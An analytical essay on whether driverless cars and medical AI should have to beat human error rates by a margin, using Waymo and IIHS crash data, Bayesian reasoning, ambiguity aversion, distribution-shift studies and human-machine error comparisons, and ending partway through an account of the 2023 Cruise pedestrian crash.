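### Where does the evidence on driverless cars stand?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, but human drivers report few of theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in 50 million miles.

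| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common (68% to 89%). The Austin result doesn't show whether Waymo is safer or less safe than human drivers, because Waymo had 2 crashes there and the expected number at the human rate was 1.9. The judgement about calling the police is subjective, though the researchers counted every doubtful case against Waymo. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and added that the federal data are too poor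 to monitor a large expansion.

None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence about the risk of death. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal-crash rate would have a one in three chance of having none, and by the rule of three, the data are compatible with a rate up to 2.7 times the human one.

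Waymo's own analysis covers five times the distance, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers, it finds 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The last figure means about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

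Its count of 3 includes fatal crashes, however, so at most 3 of the crashes it covers were fatal. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes over this distance. The comparison is rough, because the mix of cities has changed and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category when it cannot get the police report. If all 3 were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have 3 or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo's cars are therefore probably less deadly than human drivers, but we cannot prove it from the deaths alone.

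Commentators disagree about how much this gap matters. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that when an outcome is too rare to compare, researchers normally use a more common one. Its writer, who discloses being married to an employee of Google, Waymo's sister company, concedes that the data on deaths show very little. As of September 2025, Waymo's cars had been present at two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, and it was not clear that they had contributed to either.

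The reply is convincing for the kinds of crash that Waymo's cars have had so far. With 82% fewer injury crashes, the cars could match the human death rate only if each of their injury crashes were 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's. In that case we would expect serious injuries to have fallen by less than minor ones, but they have fallen by more. Injury counts are much weaker evidence about a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet, such as many cars running red lights on the same morning because of a bad update.

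### How far can anyone extrapolate from it?

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a message in the same mailing-list discussion, lists reasons to doubt that past miles predict future safety. Koopman is an engineer who has written several books on the subject. Software updates, which may come weekly, and changes in the surroundings can each make earlier experience irrelevant. The human crash rate varies widely with the conditions, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. A good overall record can also hide risks to particular people.

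Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving an update might require. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs another 19 million miles to reach the same confidence. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

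On these terms, a company that updates its cars every few weeks could never prove anything about deaths, but it can learn quickly about injuries. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of more than 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the last three months of that period, or nearly 4 million a week. At its usual rate, it has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update made the cars as bad as human drivers, it would have about 15, and Waymo would notice within days. The extra deaths would take far longer to show up, because even at the human rate the fleet would have only one fatal crash every three months or so.

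The existing record is less reliable for predicting safety in new places. The five areas in Waymo's analysis get hardly any snow, and its figures cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeway driving in which its cars entered closed construction lanes. Situations the cars have never met are also hard to test for.

The choice of human baseline can greatly change the estimated safety benefit. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police. That allowance explains almost all of the difference between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The area used by Teoh and colleagues includes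 Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in the city, which is 90% below Waymo's baseline and 47% below the one from Teoh and colleagues. The cars have a lower rate than humans under either baseline, but the 90% reduction is not a fixed measure of their advantage.

Professional drivers might be a harder comparison. A report by the group Impact NYC found that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, disputes the report. Waymo had only about 3 serious crashes, so the comparison depends heavily on how each side defines "serious" and on the figure used for human drivers.

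The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes comes from having fewer people there to get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain much of the reduction in airbag crashes, which is just as large, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

Selective reporting limits what the record shows about the rest of the industry. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and of the companies in the IIHS data, only Waymo published enough to calculate a rate. A company with a bad record has less reason to volunteer its mileage. Cruise, a rival that General Motors closed in 2024, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data, over an unknown distance. According to Bloomberg, California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about a car that dragged a pedestrian.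 Even if Waymo's record is excellent, a regulator has good reason to ask the next company for its own proof of safety.

### What margin does doubt justify?

Someone who minimises expected harm has no reason to demand a lower error rate from a machine just because its error rate is uncertain, though many people think otherwise. Suppose human drivers have 1 serious crash per million miles, and a new machine is equally likely to have 0.2 or 1.6. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) There is a 50% chance that the machine is worse, so it would fail any test that required 95% confidence that it is safer. But its expected rate is (0.2 + 1.6)/2 = 0.9, which is below the human rate because the possible improvement is larger than the possible increase in crashes. This person would therefore accept the machine without adding a margin.

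A margin does appear if the person has reason to expect the machine to be bad. Say that before any testing they expect r crashes per million miles, and hold this belief as firmly as if it rested on b million miles of driving. The machine then has x crashes in m million miles. With a standard mathematical form for the prior belief (a gamma distribution), the updated estimate is

expected rate = (rb + x) / (b + m)

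If the human rate is h, the machine is acceptable when this is no more than h, which means

measured rate x/m ≤ h − b(r − h)/m

The last term is the margin. It is zero if the person expected the machine to equal a human (r = h), and negative if they expected it to be better. For a sceptic it is positive, and it halves each time the mileage doubles. The table gives the number of crashes each person would allow when h = 1 and b = 10. For comparison, the last column gives the number allowed by a test that requires 95% confidence that the machine is no worse than a human. As before, k is the human rate divided by the highest measured rate allowed.

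| Miles driven | Neutral, r = 1 | Sceptic, r = 3 | 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 20 (k = 1) | 0 (no finite k) | 12 (k = 1.7) |
| 40 million | 40 (k = 1) | 20 (k = 2) | 29 (k = 1.4) |
| 100 million | 100 (k = 1) | 80 (k = 1.25) | 83 (k = 1.2) |
| 1 billion | 1,000 (k = 1) | 980 (k = 1.02) | 947 (k = 1.06) |

The 95% test also gets easier to pass as the machine drives farther, but minimising expected harm does not require it. A regulator who insists on the test treats approving a bad machine as roughly 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That may be sensible for a drug with many alternatives, but it is harder to defend when the alternative is human drivers, who are known to kill people at a steady rate.

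There are two decent reasons to start with r above h for a new company. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are extremely improbable are "so often wrong". And if a regulator mainly sees the records of companies that chose to publish, some of those records will be good partly because of luck. These reasons matter little once a company has a long record. Someone who had expected Waymo's cars to have three times the human rate of injury crashes, and held this belief as firmly as in the table, would by now estimate a rate 72% below the human one.

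Mistakes that are hard to reverse can justify a margin even without a sceptical prior. Suppose the earlier machine, with a rate of either 0.2 or 1.6, could be used in a city where people drive 100 million miles a year for ten years. Suppose also that a trial too small to do much harm would reveal within a year which rate is correct.

If the city can withdraw the machine freely, approving it now leads to an expected 630 crashes over the decade, and waiting for the trial leads to 640. The two choices differ only in the first year, so the city should approve the machine as soon as its expected rate is below 1. If the city can never withdraw the machine, approving it now leads to an expected 900 crashes, and waiting is much better. It would then have to be 88% sure that the machine is the good kind before approving it without a trial. At that point the expected rate is 0.36, so irreversibility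 alone produces a k of about 2.7.

Allowing driverless taxis is mostly reversible for now, as California showed when it took Waymo's cars off the freeways. This could change if human taxi drivers leave the trade and a city comes to depend on the fleet. The effects of an early crash could also be hard to reverse. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from a crash by an immature system could stop the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues mention that a single crash helped shut down Uber's programme, and another helped shut down Cruise's. So a person who wants driverless cars to succeed may have a reason to hold back the first ones. But waiting is not fully reversible either, because some people will die in human-driven cars in the meantime.

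### Is it reasonable to dislike unknown odds?

Some people would want a margin even if the machine's average estimate were better than the human one and every decision were reversible, because they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. The usual example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that they think black is less likely than red and the second suggests that they think it is more likely.

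Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 how such choices can follow from a consistent rule. The person considers all the probabilities that the evidence allows, judges each option by the one that makes it look worst, and picks the option whose worst case is best. If the evidence allows a probability of 1 that the machine's rate is 1.6 rather than 0.2, the person judges the machine by 1.6 and chooses the human rate of 1, even though the machine's two possible rates average 0.9.

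Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that this is a poor standard of rationality. People who avoid the black bet may be applying a rule of thumb from daily life, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more than they do. The rule misleads them with Ellsberg's urn, which nobody has rigged. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also showed that new information can make ambiguity-averse people reverse their choices. In the urn example, a person chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, they have to compare black with red, and by the worst-case rule they switch to red. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the person knows in advance that this news could only make them regret their choice, and might pay not to hear it.

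It is strange for a safety regulator to prefer not to see free evidence. Defenders of ambiguity aversion, such as Marciano Siniscalchi, have answered that someone who foresees changing their mind can plan around it. Planning this way protects the person from being exploited, but it gives the regulator no good reason to refuse the evidence.

The suspicion behind the rule of thumb does make sense for machines in one respect, because the company seeking approval usually knows more about its cars than the regulator does. A Bayesian can allow for this without being averse to unknown odds as such, by using a sceptical prior or, better, by requiring the company to hand over its mileage and crash data.

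Ambiguity aversion does not always favour the human. Two careful estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco are 1.27 and 6.71 per million miles, a more than fivefold difference, while Waymo's rate there is known much more precisely. Someone who judged every option by its worst case would have to use 6.71 for human drivers. In practice, people tend to treat the familiar option as the known one and rarely ask how well it has been measured.

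### Should the margin shrink as miles accumulate?

For ordinary crashes, the margin for doubt should shrink as evidence accumulates, and it should already be close to zero in the cities where Waymo has driven most. A regulator who still demanded a large k there because of doubt would need a prior so sceptical that almost no record could overcome it. Part of the margin should return after a major redesign or a move to a snowy city, because some of the doubt returns. It can shrink again within weeks for injuries, but for deaths that may take hundreds of millions of miles.

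Mileage is the wrong measure for a fault that would strike the whole fleet at once. If such a fault is equally likely to appear in any year, the rule of three applies to years rather than miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and about six years without a mass accident rule out only a rate above one every two years. A fleet ten times as large would cover miles ten times as fast but need just as many years to improve this bound. A regulator can therefore drop the margin on ordinary crashes and still keep the separate requirements for shared faults.

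## Does success on familiar cases predict success on new ones?

A safety record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo's injury figures come from places with hardly any snow, and a trial of an X-ray program covers one clinic's patients and scanners. Anyone who uses such a record to predict safety elsewhere assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, or that whatever produced the good results will also work on the new cases. We make this assumption about people all the time, usually with good reason.

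### What a driving test leaves out

A driving test takes less than an hour, but it can entitle someone to drive for decades on roads and in weather that the examiner never saw them handle. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. The candidate drove competently on an ordinary route.
2. Nearly everyone old enough to take the test has ordinary perception, common sense and a fear of injury.
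3. People with those abilities and basic driving skills can usually cope with things the test leaves out, such as a burst tyre or another car running a red light.
4. The candidate will therefore probably drive acceptably after the test too.

Koopman makes much the same argument in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). He counts the minimum age as part of the test, so a 12-year-old can't get a licence just by parking perfectly. He treats being 16 as a proxy for understanding consequences and for becoming more careful when a situation is unclear.

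A machine may drive the test route better than any teenager, but parking smoothly does not show that it has the perception, common sense and fear that humans bring to driving. The software may have learned to handle ordinary streets without any ability to tell when a street is not ordinary. It might still drive well everywhere, but unless we know that it shares those human traits, passing the test is weak evidence that it will.

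A 2018 article in Scientific American took the opposite view. It argued that regulators approve medicines by their results, without needing to know how they work, and should do the same for self-driving cars by requiring a driving test. Judging by results is reasonable if the results come from a fair sample of the conditions of use. Researchers try to recruit patients for drug trials who resemble those who will take the drug, but a single driving test covers very few of the situations a car will encounter.

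A test can still keep out bad machines, since a car that fails it is not ready. Fortune (2024) reports that the engineer Henry Liu proposed a driver's test for automated vehicles partly because there was no better option. Third parties already ran basic tests in Europe and China, while the United States relied on companies to certify their own cars.

### Does a medical examination test a machine?

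Professional examinations raise the same problem for language models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Vals AI, which compares models, has retired MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, because almost all recent models score above 95% on it.

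*Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of test validity. A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. A medical licensing exam for humans can have predictive validity without covering everything, because the examiners know what else a medical graduate can do.

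Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI, because the designers of such tests calibrate them on a particular human population. To compare two groups by their scores, one needs measurement invariance:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In words, two test-takers of equal ability must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If language models score higher than doctors of equal clinical ability, the exam overrates the models. The paper is mainly about intelligence and personality, where it is unclear whether a model has the trait at all. Medical knowledge is a clearer case, because a model that answers 96% of the questions plainly has a lot of it. But the model may lack other abilities that examiners take for granted in a person with that score.

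*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests some of these abilities directly, with 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a bleed in the brain, but has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. In another, about measuring blood pressure after an amputation, OpenAI's o1 answered that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The best models were also overconfident. Licensing exams don't include questions about whether someone without a brain can have a brain bleed, because any candidate who knows the rest of the material knows that too.

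The questions were meant to exploit weaknesses in language models, so these scores do not estimate how often a model would fail in a clinic. The five doctors also got many of the questions wrong. On the 20 that most of the doctors missed, the doctors averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. Selecting questions that doctors missed lowers the doctors' average, but the model did about as well on these 20 as on the other 80, so the questions that were hard for doctors were not especially hard for the model. If that holds more widely, a doctor's sense of which cases are difficult is a poor guide to where the model needs checking.

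Later work found similar gaps. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, gave the same unusual questions to 61 models, which averaged 37% on them and 78% on MedQA. Many of those models were small, so the averages are weak evidence of how the best ones perform. *MedEinst* (2026) compared ordinary diagnostic cases with altered versions and found that familiar patterns still easily misled leading models that had high accuracy on the ordinary cases.

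Even changing the form of a question can lower a model's score. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer in each of 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) changed questions in several ways, such as removing the answer options or requiring the model to identify every correct statement. The best of their 21 models lost 31 percentage points in Polish and 28.4 in English.

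Neither study gave the altered questions to people. Human candidates also use the answer options to rule out wrong answers and guess, and would lose marks without them. The results therefore show that exam scores overstate what these models can do unaided, but not that the scores overstate models' abilities more than doctors'.

There is also evidence that success on exams can carry over to real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) included real emergency cases in their comparison in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe to make clinical decisions alone, but concedes that o1 beat attending physicians at every diagnostic stage measured in a blinded test on such cases. It objects that someone had already collected the information, whereas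 a doctor in a clinic has to ask the right questions of a patient who may leave things out. The model was therefore better at part of the job, but its ability to question patients needs a separate test.

### Three ways in which cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Here x is the input, such as an X-ray, and y is the right answer, such as the patient's disease. Distribution shift has three main forms.

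In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs, P(x), change, but the probability of each answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, two hospitals may stain tissue slides differently, though the same cells are cancerous in both. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) measured the effect on a program trained on one hospital's slides. Its AUC, the chance that it scored a random positive sample above a random negative one, fell from 98% on new slides from that hospital to 94% on slides from another. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

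In label shift, some conditions become more or less common, so P(y) changes, but each condition looks the same as before. Suppose a program misses 20% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In a screening clinic where 1% of patients are sick, its error rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.15%. In a specialist clinic where half are sick, its error rate more than doubles to 12.5%, even though it is as accurate as before on sick patients and on healthy ones.

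In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Turning right on red after stopping is usually legal in California but usually illegal in New York City. A fever and a cough that meant flu one winter may mean a new virus the next. Concept drift is often the hardest form of shift to notice because the input looks normal.

A small number of new cases can reverse a comparison between a machine and a human. Imagine a machine that makes errors in 2% of cases like those in its trial and 30% of new ones, and a human who makes errors in 4% of both. If a fraction q of all cases are new, the machine's error rate is

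2% × (1 − q) + 30% × q = 2% + 28% × q

Suppose a human errs in 4% of cases, whether familiar or new, while a machine errs in 2% of familiar cases and 30% of new ones. The machine's overall error rate exceeds the human's once more than about 7% of cases are new. In a trial with only familiar cases, the machine would make half as many errors as the human, however large the trial. If 10% of the cases in use are new, the machine's error rate is 4.8%, compared with the human's 4%.

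Assuming that people's error rate stays at 4% on new cases is generous to people. If it rises to 12%, the machine does worse overall only when new cases exceed 10% of all cases. If it rises to 30%, like the machine's, the machine never does worse. The comparison depends on how much each one's accuracy falls on new cases, which most studies measure only for the machine.

### How much worse do machines get?

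Medical programs often get worse when they move to another hospital, but average scores can obscure what has changed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two models developed on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. On another American collection, CheXpert, one model's AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, so it still ranked patients well. But a program reports a disease only when its score passes a cut-off, and the cut-offs chosen on the original data worked badly on CheXpert. This model detected 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) in the original data but only 0.8% in CheXpert. Detection of some other diseases improved.

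A hospital that checked only the ranking would have approved a program that almost never reported oedema. But hospitals can easily find this fault with a local trial, and adjusting the cut-offs may fix much of it because the ranking was still good.

When *NeuroPlast* moved a small skin cancer model from images taken in Vienna to images taken in Barcelona, the share of melanomas the model detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. But the model had already missed more than half of the melanomas in the Vienna images and should not have been approved there either, so its decline is poor evidence about how good programs perform on new cases.

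In contrast, a model can lose accuracy on new cases and still be more accurate than people. *Bilateral disease in the classic subtype of papillary thyroid carcinoma* describes a model that predicts whether a thyroid cancer has affected both sides of the gland. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% in the original validation to 82.5% in an external group of 120 patients. Radiologists working without the model were 58.3% to 72.0% accurate on the external cases, depending on their experience. A rule that rejected any model whose accuracy dropped at a new hospital would have rejected this one and left the task to less accurate radiologists.

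The best direct comparisons of people and machines on strange inputs use pictures of everyday objects. In 2018, people were far better than the best models at recognising distorted images. Newer models are trained on huge web collections that include blur, noise and most other common distortions, so the old tests no longer contain anything new for them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions unlikely to appear online, such as rebuilding a picture out of bent vertical lines. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory.

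The best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions and about as well on the other three. People beat every model on the most extreme version of the vertical-line distortion. Participants had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and had to choose from 16 categories, much as a machine would be tested. They might have done better with more time, though drivers often have less than 2.5 seconds to judge what they see.

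People also get worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an older set of experiments and found that human accuracy on distorted pictures differed significantly from normal in 58 of 65 conditions. People often outperformed the models on heavily blurred pictures, but not on most other kinds of distorted picture.

These results refute the general claim that humans can handle unfamiliar cases and machines cannot. They are weaker evidence about driving or medicine, where recognising an object is only the first step. A car may correctly identify a traffic cone and still drive into the closed lane behind it, as Waymo's cars did.

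### New problems as a fleet grows

In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects new problems with every tenfold growth in fleet size. A company with 10 cars mainly has to avoid hitting things. With 100, it also has to deal with wet concrete, towed vehicles and passengers getting out in dangerous places. At about 1,000, it regularly meets situations that people can muddle through but the software handles poorly. In one of Koopman's examples, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and move it after a grass fire closed a road near San Francisco. A fleet of a million cars would routinely meet one-in-a-million situations.

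If a situation comes up once in 100 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 10 cars will meet it about once in 200 years, 1,000 cars once in two years, and a million cars 500 times a year. The record of a small fleet will therefore leave out most of what a large one will meet.

But the rate per mile is the same for all three fleets, and human drivers encounter grass fires too. Growth alone does not make the cars more dangerous than the drivers they replace. A commenter on Koopman's essay objected that he counts every oddity of driverless cars but treats human drivers as neutral, though they also do many strange and disruptive things. This is a fair objection to using a list of incidents as a comparison, but it doesn't affect Koopman's point that some remedies stop working at scale, as when a police officer can move one stuck car but not hundreds.

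A fleet like Waymo's will also meet rare situations long before most individual drivers do. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, and by early 2026 Waymo's fleet was covering that distance in less than two days. Engineers can use each rare situation to improve every car.

In *LAION-C*, training on pictures with the new distortions raised one model's accuracy on the vertical lines from 51% to 94%. But the training set had more than 336,000 pictures, and nobody can collect that many examples of a grass fire blocking a road, although simulation may help. Yoshida and Koopman add in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that new rare situations keep arising, so a company will never catch them all.

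### Limits on where a machine may work

A regulator worried about new cases could demand fewer errors in the trial, but this helps surprisingly little. The table shows how common new cases must become before the machine from the earlier example makes more errors than the human, whose error rate is still 4%.

| Change to the machine | Share of new cases at which it becomes worse than the human |
|---|---|
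| None | 7% |
| Errors on familiar cases fall from 2% to 1% | 10% |
| No errors at all on familiar cases | 13% |
| Errors on new cases fall from 30% to 15% | 15% |
| The machine hands 80% of new cases to the human | 28% |

Even eliminating all errors on familiar cases helps less than halving the errors on new ones. Doubling k in the trial, from 2 to 4, raises the threshold only from 7% to 10%. It makes more sense to require trials in several hospitals or cities, with deliberately unusual cases, and to report the results separately. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) did this for patients at outside hospitals. The model did markedly worse on those who differed most from the patients in its development data, and the usual single average had hidden the difference.

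Another remedy is to keep the machine out of untested conditions. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain, which may be limited to certain streets, speeds and weather. The University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* reported an early version of the idea in 2015. Many places restrict new drivers at first and relax the limits as they gain experience. The researcher Michael Sivak argued that this approach did not suit self-driving cars, because a car that lacks the hardware or software for snow gains nothing from practice in sunshine. But he thought a provisional licence would make sense for a car that its manufacturer had not yet prepared for snow or darkness.

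Such a limit is stricter than anything we ask of most adult drivers, whose licences usually let them drive in snow they have never seen. It also sacrifices less than requiring a low error rate everywhere, because the machine can keep working where it is better than a person. But excluding the machine does harm if the human is worse even in the new conditions. The thyroid program made more errors on the external patients, but still far fewer than the radiologists, so a ban there would have been a mistake. A regulator should therefore exclude conditions provisionally, until someone has compared the machine with the human in them.

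Restricting machines to familiar settings does not exclude every new case. A fire or a power cut can happen on a street where the cars have driven for years, and a new disease can reach a hospital that has tested its software thoroughly. Yoshida and Koopman say that a car must then detect that it cannot handle the situation, get to a temporarily safe position and call a human who can resolve the problem. The last row of the table shows how valuable this could be, even if the machine misses a fifth of the new cases. It assumes that the machine rarely hands over familiar cases by mistake and that a human is always available. A human may not be available when many cars need help at once, as San Francisco's blackout showed. Overconfident models, like those in the test with unusual medical questions, would also fail to hand over many of the cases that need a human.

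When a regulator can neither limit the conditions in which a machine is used nor find out how it performs on new cases, requiring a lower error rate is a reasonable stopgap. That requirement should end once proper tests are available. The regulator can then allow new conditions one at a time, such as rain and later snow for a car. A hospital has to keep testing even if it never changes the program or its permitted uses, because its patients, scanners and diseases will change.

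## Are errors that people do not expect more harmful than familiar ones?

A trial can measure how many errors a machine makes, but how many of those errors hurt anyone also depends on whether people catch them in time. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that our ways of catching errors developed around human ones. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Surgical teams mark the limb they are about to operate on and count their instruments afterwards. Checks like these may miss a mistake that no person would make.

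The argument is consistent with the parity view, because it doesn't require that a strange error be worse in itself. Strangeness matters mainly through the middle term of this formula:

harm reaching victims = number of errors × share that nobody catches × average harm per error

Suppose a hospital's doctors make 100 prescribing errors a month and its pharmacists catch 90% of them, so 10 reach patients. A program makes only 50 errors, but the pharmacists catch just 60% of them because they are used to doctors' errors, so 20 reach patients. If all the errors are equally harmful, the program does twice as much harm as the doctors even though it makes half as many errors. The table shows how the error standard the program has to meet depends on the share of its errors that the pharmacists catch.

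| Share of the program's errors that pharmacists catch | Errors reaching patients, out of 50 | Most errors the program could make and still match the doctors | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 200 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that unfamiliar errors could also be easier to catch, which would justify a laxer standard. Differences in how often errors are caught matter most when safeguards are good. If checks stop 99% of human errors and 98% of a machine's, each machine error does twice as much harm on average as a human one. If they stop 10% of human errors and none of the machine's, each machine error does only 11% more harm.

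### Do machines make different mistakes from people?

Schneier and Sanders argue that unexpected errors are more harmful. They say that a person who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing, whereas a language model's errors are scattered across subjects and it states wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Their argument comes from a January 2025 essay, not an experiment, and describes much weaker models than today's.

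*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) measured one such difference in a test of remembering strings of digits. In one setup, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically got one or two digits wrong in the middle of an otherwise correct string. A clerk who checked only the length would catch 45% of the human errors but 13% of the models', so the models would need a k of about 1.6 to let the same number through. Errors unlike human ones can still be easy to catch, though. In another setup, the models often cut the string short, and the same clerk would easily catch those errors.

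On other tasks, the errors of people and machines look more alike. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They had a language model search for small changes to the correct rule that would produce each wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of the errors made by people and about half of those made by the reasoning models they tested. Both groups tended to oversimplify the rule or settle for one that fitted only some of the examples. The other errors remain unexplained, and probably include any really alien ones.

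*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem could cause people and models to make similar mistakes. For instance, both could work out when some soup would get warmer, but not that it would get colder on the table. When people repeated the problems, their accuracy was moderately consistent (a correlation of 0.60), so their errors were not just lapses of attention.

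Errors can also be hard to catch when they happen in situations that people find routine. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu's estimate that about 95% of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or hand over control are routine for humans. Zipper's own examples include driving into flood water and through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. A person supervising such a car would have little reason to be more alert just before it failed.

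### Can people tell when a machine will fail?

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then asked again after showing them the model's answer to a different question. They used 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task to train a program to predict when people would change their minds, and compared its predictions with how eight models actually performed.

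For a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who requires 99% confidence, it scored worst, at 0.379, although the other models scored only slightly higher (0.381 to 0.392). After seeing impressive answers, people expected too much. In one example, a smaller model correctly calculated a figure in economics but then failed at basic arithmetic. These models are now very old, and people saw only one answer before judging, so the scores are poor evidence about regular users of current models.

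The paper's theoretical point doesn't depend on the date. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who understands the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. The same user may trust the second with all three kinds of question, and if those are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. Bad predictions about what a machine can do therefore increase both the number of errors and the share that nobody catches.

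### The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman started crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the lane of a driverless Cruise taxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. She tumbled over the Nissan and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at nearly 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the first collision. The Cruise car ran over her with its front wheel and stopped.

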